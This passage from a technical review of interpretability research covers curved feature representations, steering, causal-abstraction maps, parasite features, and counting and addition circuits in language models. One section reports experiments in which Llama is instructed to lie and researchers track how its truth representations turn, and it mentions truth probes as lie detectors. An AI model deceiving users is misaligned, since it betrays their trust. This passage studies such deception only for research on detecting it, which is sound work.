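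The high correlations could also arise even if the activations did not encode alphabetical order. Suppose each letter had its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. Every pair of letters would then be the same distance apart in a straight line, but a path through them in alphabetical order would grow by the same amount with each letter. If the outputs also changed in equal steps, distances along the two paths would correlate perfectly. Fitting both curves through the letters in a shuffled order would show how much of the 0.999 correlation comes from this effect.

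A flat circle does not explain the jumps. On a circle of radius 1, the straight line from Monday to Thursday passes within 0.22 of the centre, but it still crosses the directions of Tuesday and Wednesday, in that order. If a model used only the angle, as Mistral largely did in the tests by Engels and colleagues, its output would pass through both days. The jumps suggest that the days also differ outside the plane of the circle. The higher-frequency waves that Karkada and colleagues predict would have this effect, but so would seven separate features, because a mixture of the Monday and Thursday directions would contain no Tuesday component.

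### Working back from the outputs

The reverse test provides stronger evidence. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a path along the output curve and used numerical optimisation to search for activations that would produce each output on it. Many different activations could have produced the same output, because the search covered 32 dimensions and the outputs for weekdays have only eight categories. Even so, the activations it found lay fairly close to the activation curve. The fit, measured as R², was 0.77 for weekdays (compared with 0.42 for a straight line), 0.75 for months (0.32), 0.78 for letters (0.23) and 0.47 for ages (0.24). This measure counts only the directions in which the curve itself extends, so it ignores any movement in other directions.

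Wurgaft and colleagues describe all three kinds of path as shortest paths, each under a different measure of length. For straight-line steering, a step has the same length everywhere. For steering along the curve, a step is longer where natural activations are rare, so the shortest path stays where they are common. In the reverse test, the length of a step depends on how much it changes the output. The results suggest that the last two measures give similar paths, which is the paper's main evidence that the curve matters to the model's behaviour.

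Another experiment used shapes that the model could not have learned from its training text. The researchers assigned arbitrary words to the points of a 5 × 5 grid and prompted the model with the words along a random walk on the grid. When the walk was long enough, the model predicted words for neighbouring points, and its activations formed a curved sheet that reproduced the grid. Steering along one coordinate of the fitted sheet moved the predicted position vertically with little horizontal change, and steering along the other did the reverse. Steering along straight lines again produced jumps. Distances along the sheet correlated at 0.99 with distances in the outputs, compared with 0.90 for straight-line distances. For a 9 × 9 grid rolled into a cylinder, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.81.

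The team also trained a small recurrent network to predict video frames of Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a car must build up momentum to climb out of a valley. When they steered along the curve of car positions, the car in the decoded frames moved smoothly up the hill. When they steered along a straight line, it blurred or appeared in an ambiguous place, then jumped to the end. These frames are better evidence about behaviour than the correlations, which were 0.99 along the curve and 0.06 for straight lines. The correlations are weak evidence because the researchers calculated the "output" probabilities from the distance between an activation and the average activation at each position, so both curves describe the same activations.

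In the language tasks, Wurgaft and colleagues used the known relations between each concept's values to fit the curves. The answers were also values of the concept itself, so its shape appeared directly in the outputs. They note that this may not hold for concepts such as refusal or sycophancy. They also edited the answer itself, rather than an intermediate quantity that the model still had to calculate with, so the experiments do not show that the model uses the curve to do arithmetic.

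All of this is compatible with Olah's version of the LRH, because a weekday circle still lies in a flat plane and the fitted curves for all four language tasks lie within 64 dimensions. But it contradicts the assumption that a point halfway along a straight line has a meaning halfway between those of the two ends. Wurgaft and colleagues suspect that this mismatch between position and meaning causes many of the known problems with steering vectors, although the surrounding text can also change what a vector does.

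### Any network, any algorithm

A position on a fitted curve is a non-linear function of the activation. Researchers who allow such functions must decide how complicated they may be. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that the results mean very little without a limit on this complexity.

The proof concerns causal abstraction, a theory of when a network implements an algorithm. The algorithm has variables, such as the starting day in a weekday question. An invertible function φ, called an alignment map, turns each activation into an equally long list of numbers, and the researcher assigns some of these numbers to each variable. The test is an interchange intervention on these numbers instead of on the activation itself:

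h_new = φ⁻¹(swap(φ(h_b), φ(h_s)))

The algorithm counts as an abstraction of the network if making any such swap in both produces matching outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the outputs match. Distributed alignment search is the special case in which φ is a rotation.

If φ can be any invertible function, then any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

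- The possible inputs are countable, which is true of texts and digital images.
- Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network performs the task correctly.

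The proof turns φ into a lookup table. Suppose the base input is "two days after Monday" and the source input is "three days after Thursday". The map gives each input its own label, which is possible because there are more than enough real numbers for a countable set of inputs, and writes that label into every coordinate. The base might become (0.12, 0.12) and the source (0.34, 0.34). If the first coordinate stands for the starting day, the swap produces (0.34, 0.12). No input has this list, so the map back to activations can send it anywhere. The two labels together determine the new question, "two days after Thursday", so the map sends the list to an activation for which the network outputs "Saturday". The third condition guarantees that such an activation exists, and there are always enough of them to give each swapped list its own.

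The proof repeats this construction layer by layer. The network never has to combine Thursday with two, because the map has already computed the answer and produced a matching activation.

### Passing the test without being able to do the task

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training can find it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* therefore compared rotations with reversible neural networks, which are flexible but still invertible.

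In the first task, a small network with three layers of 16 units was given two pairs of vectors and had to output true if both pairs matched or both differed, and false if only one pair matched. Linear maps could locate the two comparisons in the earlier layers, but their accuracy dropped substantially in the third. Non-linear maps showed no such drop, so where the comparisons appeared to be located depended on the choice of map. The most flexible maps also reached over 80% accuracy on an untrained network with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%.

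The second task used the Pythia language models. After "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a variable that records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. The models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but those with 31 million and 70 million did not. Non-linear maps nevertheless reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size. These models could not do the task, so they did not meet even the fifth condition.

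Flexible maps have limits in practice. One proposed algorithm for the first task copies the first vector and does the rest in a single step. For this algorithm, accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. The non-linear map could memorise 1,000 training examples, with accuracy above 99% on them, but with 1,280,000 it could not get above 55% even on the examples it had trained on.

A linear map may miss real structure, such as the magnitude code in small recurrent networks, but an unrestricted map finds whatever structure the researcher looks for.

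### Limiting the map

One response is to limit how complex the map may be. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, a map with eight layers reached almost perfect accuracy at every stage of training, even before the model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect accuracy only later, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model. Comparing trained and random networks can therefore show when a map is too flexible to be informative. But it doesn't determine how much extra complexity a given gain in accuracy justifies, which researchers also debated for probes and never resolved.

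*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* also contains an experiment in which the right answer was known. The researchers trained networks to use one of two algorithms for the same logical task:

- (A and B) or (B and C)
- B and (A or C)

The two formulas always give the same result but have different intermediate variables. Linear maps scored about 100% for whichever formula the network had learned. For the other formula, they scored about 75% when the network had learned the first and 65% when it had learned the second. Non-linear maps scored nearly perfectly for both formulas in both networks. This favours linear maps, since only they distinguished the learned formula from the other. But training had placed the variables in fixed groups of neurons, which guaranteed that a linear map would fit, so the experiment cannot show that linear maps would identify the right formula in a network with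 a non-linear code.

Another response is to test the map on unfamiliar inputs. In the main experiment with Pythia, the test sentences were new but reused names from training. When the researchers used different names for training and testing, non-linear maps failed on the random network but still worked perfectly on the trained one, where linear maps also did reasonably well. This test distinguishes the two networks without assuming a linear code, and it suggests that the earlier success on random networks relied on memorised names.

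Geiger and colleagues' reply centres on generalisation. They compare the theorem to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who claimed that almost any physical system implements any computation if implementation is defined loosely. Geiger and colleagues accept that a network that passes the swap test implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map gives control over the network's output. But they deny that every such algorithm is a good explanation, because a good explanation should predict what happens on untested inputs.

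Their example is a child who can tell whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation. If the child first compares the pictures within each pair and then compares the two results, the skill should carry over from pictures of faces to pictures of arrows. They cite a similar result for language models, in which variables found with linear maps helped predict whether a model would handle variants of a task correctly. A contrived lookup table is unlikely to help make such predictions. On this view, linear maps have no special status, and the right restriction may differ between systems and tasks.

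Researchers can also commit to one kind of code before fitting the map. Csordás and colleagues' magnitude intervention was specific enough that it could fail, and it mostly did on recurrent networks with a linear code. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) sets a stricter limit by defining representations through linear maps that cannot lengthen any vector. This should stop a map from amplifying differences too small for the network to use, but the paper notes that several alignments can still fit the same network.

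Wurgaft and colleagues suggest using positions on curves fitted to natural activations, meaning those that real inputs produce. (Atticus Geiger co-authored both this paper and the philosophical reply.) This excludes the construction in the proof, which sends swapped lists to activations that no input produces. Requiring only closeness to natural activations would not be enough. A very small change to an activation normally leaves the answer the same, so a lookup table could send each swapped list to a point extremely close to a natural activation with the desired answer. Requiring the curve to be smooth and have only one or two coordinates is a stronger restriction.

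*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) describes three other safeguards: keeping the parts assigned to different variables separate, penalising maps that ignore causal influences, and changing several variables at once. It concludes that these reduce but do not remove the problem of contrived maps.

### Linear maps can mislead too

In the dilemma as described so far, linear maps are the safe choice. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) challenges this with an example from grammar. English verbs agree with the number of their subject, not its gender, so both "the man" and "the woman" take "is". Suppose a model has one coordinate for gender, which has no effect on the verb, and another for number, which makes the verb plural when positive. The activation for a sentence about a man might be (−1, −0.5), and for one about a woman (1, −0.5).

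We now swap only the part of the activation along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. The two activations differ by (2, 0), whose diagonal part is (1, 1). Adding this to the man's activation gives (0, 0.5). The number coordinate is now positive, so the model predicts "are". The model therefore appears to use gender to choose between "is" and "are", although gender plays no part in that choice. Sutter and colleagues call such a direction a parasite feature, because it combines a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated one that steers the output.

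They proved that an invertible linear map can always do this if the inputs form two sufficiently tight and well-separated groups along the first direction. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions. In a Pythia model with one billion parameters, they trained a map that made the subject's gender control the verb's number. The map, a rotation followed by a linear change to only two coordinates, worked on held-out sentences. Rotations alone had a weaker effect.

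Testing on new inputs may not expose a parasite feature, because both of its directions can be real and work on new inputs too. Requiring natural activations may not exclude it either. Sutter and colleagues point out that the edited activation can land in a region that the model's activations naturally occupy, but on other inputs. Makelov and colleagues described an earlier, different kind of illusion in 2024, which relied on a steering direction that was inactive on normal inputs.

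A parasite feature could also support a more plausible hypothesis than that English verbs agree with gender. In two-digit addition, a natural candidate for an intermediate variable is whether to carry a one. Replacing "carry" with "no carry" in 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier work using rotations had not found this variable in Llama 3.1 8B. The slightly more flexible map succeeded, which could have been mistaken for evidence that the model carries ones in this way.

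Two checks suggested otherwise. Sutter and colleagues moved the activation to points throughout the two-dimensional space the map had found and recorded how the answer changed. The direction that separated "carry" from "no carry" was perpendicular to the one that changed the answer. For a feature the model does use, whether the subject is singular or plural, the two directions could be aligned. When the researchers then removed the two dimensions, accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1% on average. Models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so the small drop doesn't prove that the dimensions were unused. But the same kind of map could use the carry direction to change answers by amounts other than ten, which no procedure for carrying a one would do.

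## How features are built across layers: counting and addition

The carry direction in two-digit addition passed an intervention test even though the model probably did not use it. Tracing a whole computation is a harder test, because each proposed variable must be computed from earlier parts of the network and affect later ones. Two studies have traced a computation most of the way from input to output. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, predicts where a line of text should break. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) examines how three open models add numbers. In both studies, the models represent numbers along a curve and, as far as the researchers can tell, calculate by rotating that curve.

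### Counting the characters in a line

Emails, court rulings and source code often have lines of a fixed maximum width, so a language model that learns from them has to predict where each line ends. The model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and isn't told how many characters each one contains. Gurnee and colleagues tested Haiku on ordinary prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model gave a high probability to newlines in the right places.

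In their main example the lines hold at most 50 characters, and the current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. The next word should be "aluminum". With the space before it, this word would bring the line to 51 characters, so the right prediction is a newline. If the element were tin, the line would reach only 46 characters and the word would fit. Haiku's computation has four steps:

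1. It counts the characters since the last newline.
2. At each newline token, it records the width of the line that has just ended.
3. It compares the count with the width to estimate how many characters remain.
4. It compares the remaining space with the length of the word it expects next.

A single attention head could do the first step, counting the characters since the newline, by representing the count along one direction. Suppose that the head gives each token after the newline an attention weight of 0.02 and gives the newline the rest. Suppose also that each token contributes a vector in the same direction, whose length is the token's number of characters, and that the newline contributes nothing. After 42 characters, the head's output has length 0.02 × 42 = 0.84. This works for lines of up to 50 tokens, because attention weights sum to 1.

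Haiku splits the counting among several heads in its first layer. Each head attends only to the newline for the first few tokens, then spreads its attention over recent tokens, and the heads switch at different points. One head switches after about four tokens. Until then, it pushes the estimate towards 5 to 20 characters. Afterwards, it defaults to about 40, adjusting up if the tokens it attends to are long and down if they are short.

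The output of each of these heads lies close to a straight line, but their sum follows a curve. For example, if one head moves the activation east for the first 20 characters and then stops, and a second head then moves it north, the path turns a corner that neither head could produce alone. Heads in the second layer refine this rough estimate of the count. The outputs of five first-layer heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and the outputs of eleven heads from the first two layers predict it with an R² of 0.97.

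### Why one dimension is too few and 150 too many

A linear probe trained just after these two layers predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, even though the count lies along a twisting curve rather than a straight line. Gurnee and colleagues found the curve by averaging the activations for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions hold 95% of the variance of the 150 averages. Ten features from a sparse dictionary, a tool closely related to the SAE, cover the curve. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and the next from about 45 to 65, so the two or three active at any point are enough to locate the count.

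The evidence for a curve rather than a straight line is the shape of the averages and, more importantly, how later heads use the curve. Probe accuracy is not evidence for either shape. On lines of text up to 150 characters long, an R² of 0.985 means a typical error of four or five characters, and a set of 150 classifiers, one for each count, had a typical error of five.

Representing a count as a position on a straight line has two problems. First, nearby counts are hard to distinguish. A transformer rescales each activation to a standard length before passing it to a layer, so the layer's output depends mostly on the activation's direction. A straight line of any length spans at most 180 degrees as viewed from the origin, so 150 counts along it are at most 1.2 degrees apart on average. Second, a model can't easily compare two numbers on straight lines when they are at different tokens, as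 the count and the line width are.

At the other extreme, the model could give each count its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. This would take 150 dimensions, and 42 would be no more similar to 43 than to 142. Later layers could then make no use of an estimate that was off by even one, and Haiku's estimates are often off by several.

Six dimensions are a compromise between using few dimensions and keeping nearby counts distinguishable. If the counts lie on a circle that takes 200 characters to go round, two counts 10 apart have a cosine similarity of 0.95, which makes them hard to tell apart. Adding a second and a third circle, on which the counts go round two and three times as fast, lowers their similarity over all six dimensions to 0.78. But the similarity also drops to −0.44 for counts 41 apart, then climbs back to zero for counts 67 apart. Gurnee and colleagues found rebounds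 of this kind, which they call ringing, in Haiku. They showed that ringing appears whenever many points, each similar only to its neighbours, have to fit into a few dimensions. Sine and cosine waves like those that trace these circles explain nearly as much of Haiku's curve as the same number of principal components. Karkada and colleagues predicted such waves from word counts, although here the model has to compute the character count.

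### Comparing the count with the width

The count is represented at the current token and the width at an earlier newline token, so an attention head has to combine them. The head multiplies the activation at the current token by one matrix to get a query, and the activation at the earlier token by another matrix to get a key. The inner product of the query and key determines how much attention the current token pays to the earlier one.

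If both numbers lay on straight lines, this inner product would just multiply them. The score for a count of 45 would be 45 × 50 = 2,250 with a width of 50 and 4,500 with a width of 100, even though the longer line has far more room left. Adding constants to either number would not help much, because for any given width the score would still only rise or only fall as the count grew, so it could not peak near the end of the line.

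On a circle it can. Put the count i at angle θi and the width k at angle θk, and let the head's matrices rotate the count forward by θε. The inner product is then

cos(θ(i + ε − k)),

which is largest when i = k − ε. With ε = 5, the head attends most strongly to the newline at 45 characters in a 50-character line and at 95 in a 100-character line. One fixed rotation therefore works for every width.

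Gurnee and colleagues found heads in Haiku that do this. In the residual stream, the probe directions for the count and the width were most similar when the two numbers were equal, but their cosine similarity was at most about 0.25. Multiplying the directions by one of these heads' matrices raised the maximum to almost 1, and each count then matched best with a slightly larger width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

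A single head of this kind cannot distinguish every value of the remaining space, because its output rises and falls as the end of the line approaches. For example, the first of the three heads that the paper describes gives nearly the same output with 5 characters left as with 17. The other two heads use different offsets, so their outputs change most where the first head's does not. The sum of all three outputs traces a curve in two dimensions, on which each value of the remaining space has a different position.

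The last step, checking whether the next word fits on the line, is simpler. Late in the network, the remaining space and the length of the predicted next word are represented in nearly perpendicular subspaces, and both representations are only moderately curved. Because the directions are separate, one readout can subtract the word's length from the remaining space, and a flat boundary separates "fits" from "does not fit". If the two quantities shared a single direction, 8 characters left with a 4-letter word would give the same total as 4 characters left with an 8-letter word, although only the first word fits. Gurnee and colleagues derived this boundary from averaged activations and applied it to real text. In 91% of comparisons, it ranked a position where a newline belonged above one where it did not. Some of the errors occur because Haiku does not always predict the right word.

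### Removing, replacing and fooling the count

Setting the count's six-dimensional subspace to zero in one early layer made Haiku much worse at predicting newlines and hardly affected its other predictions. In the aluminum example, the researchers also replaced the activation's encoding of 42 characters with the average encoding for other counts. Changing only these six dimensions changed whether the model broke the line. Both tests gave similar results for the two dimensions that encode the space left on the line.

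Some of the counting heads normally attend from one newline to the previous one, but in listings of code changes they also attend to "@@", which marks the start of a block of changes. In a third test, Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the aluminum example without changing the length of the line. The heads attended to it, and the model no longer predicted the newline. Of the 180 character pairs they tried, most lowered the probability of a newline only moderately. The few that disrupted the prediction badly were mostly code symbols, and these also tended to draw the heads' attention. This "visual illusion" is good evidence for how the heads find the start of a line, but it does not test the shape of the curve.

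The follow-up *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, November 2026) did test the shape, but in a different model, Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers found a similar curve, with 96.8% of the variance of its averages in three dimensions. Removing these dimensions at layer 5 raised the average error at a width of 150 from 7.6 characters to 22.5. The researchers also described the curve as an idealised helix, with two coordinates for a circle and one that grows steadily with the count, and used a linear probe to read each coordinate. Removing the three probe directions had little effect on lines of up to 150 characters, the range used to fit the probes, but did more damage on wider lines.

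One possible reason is that a probe's direction differs from the direction in which a feature changes the activation. In the earlier two-feature example, x = (f₁ + f₂, f₂) and the probe for f₁ is (1, −1). Removing everything along (1, −1) leaves (f₁/2 + f₂)(1, 1), which still depends on f₁. The helix can therefore summarize the count well without containing everything the model uses.

Other results from the same study support this. Todd and colleagues trained a small add-on to the model's early layers to move activations towards the ideal helix, without training it on where lines should break. The average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 for ordinary training on the right answers. But copying only the improved helix coordinates into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9. Training the add-on so that a single linear probe gave the correct count reduced the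 error to 7.9, so most of the benefit came from a more accurate count and little from the helix shape.

### Adding numbers by turning circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. In GPT-J, the activations for the numbers repeated with periods of 2, 5 and 10, and they also drifted steadily as the numbers grew. The paper combines these patterns, and a fourth period of 100, in the formula

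helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), …, cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

where C is a matrix that places these nine numbers in the residual stream. The first entry is a straight line, and the others are four circles that the number goes round at different speeds. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by adding angles, a method that other researchers had found in small networks and named the Clock algorithm. For 47 + 38, it works like this:

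| Period | Angle of 47 | Angle of 38 | Sum | What the sum shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 144° | 216° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 288° | 180° | Its last digit is 5 |
| 100 | 169.2° | 136.8° | 306° | It is 85 or 185 |

The straight-line part, 47 + 38, is close enough to 85 to rule out 185.

A line can represent the sum directly, without circles, but it would have to be extremely precise. In GPT-J, a straight line fits the numbers from 0 to 99 with an R² of 0.997, which still leaves a typical error of about 1.6 per number. The right answer requires a total error below 0.5. When Kantamneni and Tegmark added numbers along this line, they got fewer than 20% of the sums below 100 right, while GPT-J gets more than 80% right. On the circle with period 10, neighbouring digits are 36 degrees apart, so a small error does not change the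 digit.

To test whether the models use the helix to compute a + b, the researchers ran GPT-J on a sum with a different first number, a′ + b, and replaced the activation at a′ with the helix point for a. They measured how much this raised the logit of the right answer to a + b. The table compares this with copying the whole activation for a, and with copying only its first principal components. The last five rows show the same test on other tasks.

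| Task | Whole activation | Helix | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| Remainder of a divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

For addition, the helix reproduces most of the effect of the whole activation. Polynomials in *a* reached only 3.09, and a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no useful effect, so the method doesn't work with just any curve. Removing the helix dimensions hurt addition about as much as removing the whole activation. But principal components worked better than the helix on three of the other tasks, which suggests that GPT-J also represents numbers in ways the helix formula doesn't capture.

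The researchers then looked for the parts of GPT-J that carry out each step. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last token. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 (blocks of neurons that work on one token at a time) produce a helix for a + b, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. About 1% of the neurons are enough to get 80% of the sums right. The inputs to these neurons are periodic in a, b and a + b, with the same four periods.

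GPT-J's mistakes also fit this account. Among its wrong numerical answers, 46% are too low by exactly 10 and 28% are too high by exactly 10. An error of 10 doesn't change the answer's position on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, so the wrong answer differs from the right one only on the fourth circle and the line. Mistakes in carrying a one could also produce errors of 10, but answers 10 too low were no more common when the last digits required a carry.

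The account has a gap at its most important step. Simply adding the two points on a circle does not add their angles. For the last digits of 47 and 38, the points are (−0.31, −0.95) and (0.31, −0.95), and their sum is (0, −1.90), at 270 degrees. This is the average of the two angles and corresponds to a last digit of 7.5. The right point, (−1, 0), requires products of coordinates, as in the identity

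cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the models use identities like this one but could not find the multiplication in the network. The models might do something else, such as doubling the angle of the plain sum, which also gives 180 degrees. Some small networks trained on modular addition do that. Llama 3.1 8B probably uses other methods too, since the helix for a + b fits its activations less well. Kantamneni and Tegmark also cite Nikankin and colleagues, who hold that models do arithmetic with many separate rules of thumb rather than one algorithm. Neurons with periodic responses could be part of either kind of method.

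### Non-linear computation with linear results

Multiplying two coordinates is a non-linear computation, but its result can be an ordinary linear feature. Suppose an activation stores u and v along separate directions. A neuron can take in u + v or u − v, because both are linear readouts. If its response curves upwards like a square, a following linear step can form

uv = [(u + v)² − (u − v)²] / 4

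and write the product along a new direction. Real neurons only approximate squares, but the principle is the same as for the XOR of two bits, which two ReLU neurons computed. The layer reads linear features and writes a linear feature, and everything non-linear happens in between.

Deep networks depend on non-linear steps. If every layer were linear, the network would reduce to multiplication by a single matrix, and later layers could not compute anything that the first could not. Non-linear computation is therefore not evidence against the LRH, which is about how the network stores the inputs and outputs of each step.

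In the line-breaking case, the non-linear computation happens mainly in attention. The attention weights of the counting heads depend on where the last newline is, and comparing the count with the width involves multiplying two activations. The resulting representations are curves, but each lies in a subspace of a few dimensions, and the final decision needs only one direction. For addition, the input and the output are both represented as helices in at most nine dimensions. In both models, linear subspaces can isolate these representations, unlike the code in the small recurrent networks.

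Like Smith's direction for Arabic text, the ten count features show only a result, namely that Haiku tracks its position in the line. They do not show that a head compares this position with the line width by a rotation. Gurnee and colleagues still needed the features to get started. Their earlier attempts with only probes and interventions had failed, partly because they trained one-dimensional probes and did not know that the model keeps the width only at the newlines. Once they had the features, they could describe the computation more simply as operations on curves. They use the term "complexity tax" for the extra effort of understanding the computation one feature at a time.

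### Directions that seem to turn from layer to layer

Layers can also change how a feature relates to the answer. Yang, Chan and colleagues (*Representations in Motion*, October 2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B whether statements were true, instructing it either to be honest or to lie. For each instruction, they took the difference between the average activations for true and false statements at each layer. The two differences were roughly parallel in the early layers where true and false statements first separate, perpendicular in the middle layers, and nearly opposite by the late layers.

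The study measures this as the largest drop in cosine similarity from any layer in the first half of the network to any layer in the second half, so 0 means no change and 2 means a complete reversal. The average drop was 1.447 for lying and 1.402 for a task about two people facing each other, in which the model had to give left or right from the other person's point of view. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model first retrieves the fact and then rotates its representation to fit the instruction.

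The statistical support is mixed. Taking the largest drop over many pairs of layers gives a positive score even when the changes are random, so the researchers compared the scores with those from shuffled labels. The scores for lying and the left-right task clearly differed from chance. A task in which the model had to agree with a user's wrong opinion scored 1.162, which did not differ significantly from chance (p = 0.632). A control task using facts the model had not learned, for which the researchers expected no rotation, scored only 0.881 but differed from chance.

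A cosine that falls from 1 towards −1 also doesn't require any direction to rotate. Suppose the model has one fixed direction T for "this statement is true" and another, S, for "I will answer *True*", perpendicular to the first. Under honest instructions, the difference between true and false statements is αT + βS. When the model lies, it answers "False" to true statements, so the difference is αT − βS. If T and S have the same length, the cosine between the two is

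(α² − β²) / (α² + β²).

In early layers the model has not yet computed its answer, so β is 0 and the cosine is 1. The cosine falls to 0 when β equals α, and approaches −1 as β grows much larger than α. For it to drop by 1.447 from its starting value of 1, β needs to be only 1.6 times α. On this reading, the model computes a new feature, the XOR of "true" and "told to lie", and writes it along its own direction. A probe for the planned answer, trained on both instructions together, could help decide between the two accounts. If the probe worked equally well under both instructions, that would favour fixed directions.

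Yang and colleagues copied the average outputs of a few attention heads, most of them in layers 13 to 15, from lying runs into honest ones. The more heads they copied, the more the answers shifted towards lies and the more the directions turned. Copying the outputs of randomly chosen heads had almost no effect on either. They note that this suggests a common cause but does not show that the turning itself produces the lies.

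### How far two computations carry over

There is some evidence that models reuse the line-breaking mechanism in other tasks. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B to write sentences with a given number of words and a given last word. Three attention heads in layer 18 read the target length from the prompt, and their combined output grew as the end of the sentence approached. The same heads also worked when the prompt gave no number. After two random strings of equal length, the model predicted that a third would be just as long. When the researchers replaced the activations at the ends of the first two strings with ones from shorter strings, the model predicted that the third would end sooner.

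In these heads, too, target lengths and current positions lie on matching curves, which align best where the position equals the target. A search of ordinary text for the heads' output revealed other uses, including at the ends of quoted tweets and in the layout of text tables. Two of the three researchers also worked on the Haiku study, so they knew which pattern to look for, but the model comes from a different company.

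Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B also uses its base-10 circles for ordinary addition to answer questions such as "What month is four months after June?" The model can therefore have a circle of twelve months and still do the arithmetic on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Building on this finding, Todd and colleagues trained an early layer to place the starting month and the offset more exactly on these circles. This raised accuracy on questions with offsets of up to 95 months from 36.3% to 73.3%, slightly above the result of training on the answers. Assigning the numbers to random places on the same circles lowered accuracy to 10.2%. As with line breaks, copying only the improved circles into the original model had almost no effect.

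Other models may not be able to use these mechanisms. The addition study depends on each number being a single token, whereas Google's Gemma 2 9B reads numbers digit by digit and must somehow combine the digits first. Lee and colleagues also note that new models keep replacing the ones researchers have studied, so such findings can go out of date.

Gurnee and colleagues chose line breaking because Haiku does it well and because anyone can calculate the right count for any text. They expect such tasks to have unusually clean mechanisms. They still left out how the model combines several earlier lines into one width and how it handles words that span several tokens. For a concept such as sycophancy, nobody knows which number, if any, would vary along a curve. Since neither team picked its task at random, we cannot infer from their results what share of a model's features are curves.

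## Reading one direction in different contexts

Under the LRH, a feature should have the same direction in every text once a layer has computed it. Researchers can test this by fitting a probe in one context and applying it unchanged in another. A failure is hard to interpret because the direction may have changed, the model may have computed a different value for the feature, or the probe may have been measuring some other feature from the start. The most striking failures so far come from probes for truth, which some researchers hope to use as lie detectors.

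### One word, several directions

*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* describes two ways for a network to record which role a word plays. Take the sentences "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", and let x be the vector for the biter and y the vector for the one bitten. The first method uses role matrices, as in the earlier example of the duck and the capybara:

r = Ax + By

Suppose "dog" is (1, 0, 0, 0) and "man" is (0, 1, 0, 0). Let A leave a vector unchanged, and let B swap its first two coordinates with its last two.

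| Sentence | Plain sum, x + y | With role matrices, Ax + By |
|---|---|---|
| dog bites man | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| man bites dog | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |

With the matrices, "dog" has the direction (1, 0, 0, 0) when it bites and (0, 0, 1, 0) when it is bitten. A probe fitted only on biting dogs would miss the bitten ones. A probe along (1, 0, 1, 0) would detect dogs in both roles without distinguishing them. The paper calls such duplicate directions echo features and predicts that a sparse autoencoder would list them as if they were separate concepts.

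The second method adds a vector for the role. In the paper's version, this vector is a pointer to another word:

r = tᵢ + Aᵣpⱼ

Here tᵢ is the vector at word i, pⱼ encodes the position of word j, and Aᵣ is a matrix for the relation between the two words. In "dog bites man", the vector at "man" could be its ordinary vector plus a pointer meaning "bitten by word 1". This works because each word has its own activation. If the network added everything into one vector, the sum dog + biter + man + bitten would be the same for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog".

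Adding a role vector to a word's representation doesn't change the direction for "dog". It shifts a probe's output by the same amount for every word in that role, so a new threshold can correct for it. Multiplying by a role matrix can rotate the direction, and no change of threshold can correct for that.

Attention could easily represent the same feature in two directions related by a matrix. Suppose a layer adds information about the previous word to each activation, so that tᵢ becomes tᵢ + Atᵢ₋₁, where A is a matrix. If v is the direction for toxic content, then v means "this word is toxic" and Av means "the previous word was toxic". A probe fitted at a harmless final word would find Av, although the model's next word might depend more on v. Subtracting Av would then do little to make the text less toxic. Wattenberg and Viégas call this a predict/control discrepancy.

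They also describe a mechanism, supported by experiments by Feng and Steinhardt, in which two words belong together if a certain matrix maps them to nearly the same point. That point works like a shared ID number, but it can differ between texts, so a probe trained across many texts might not detect a consistent pattern.

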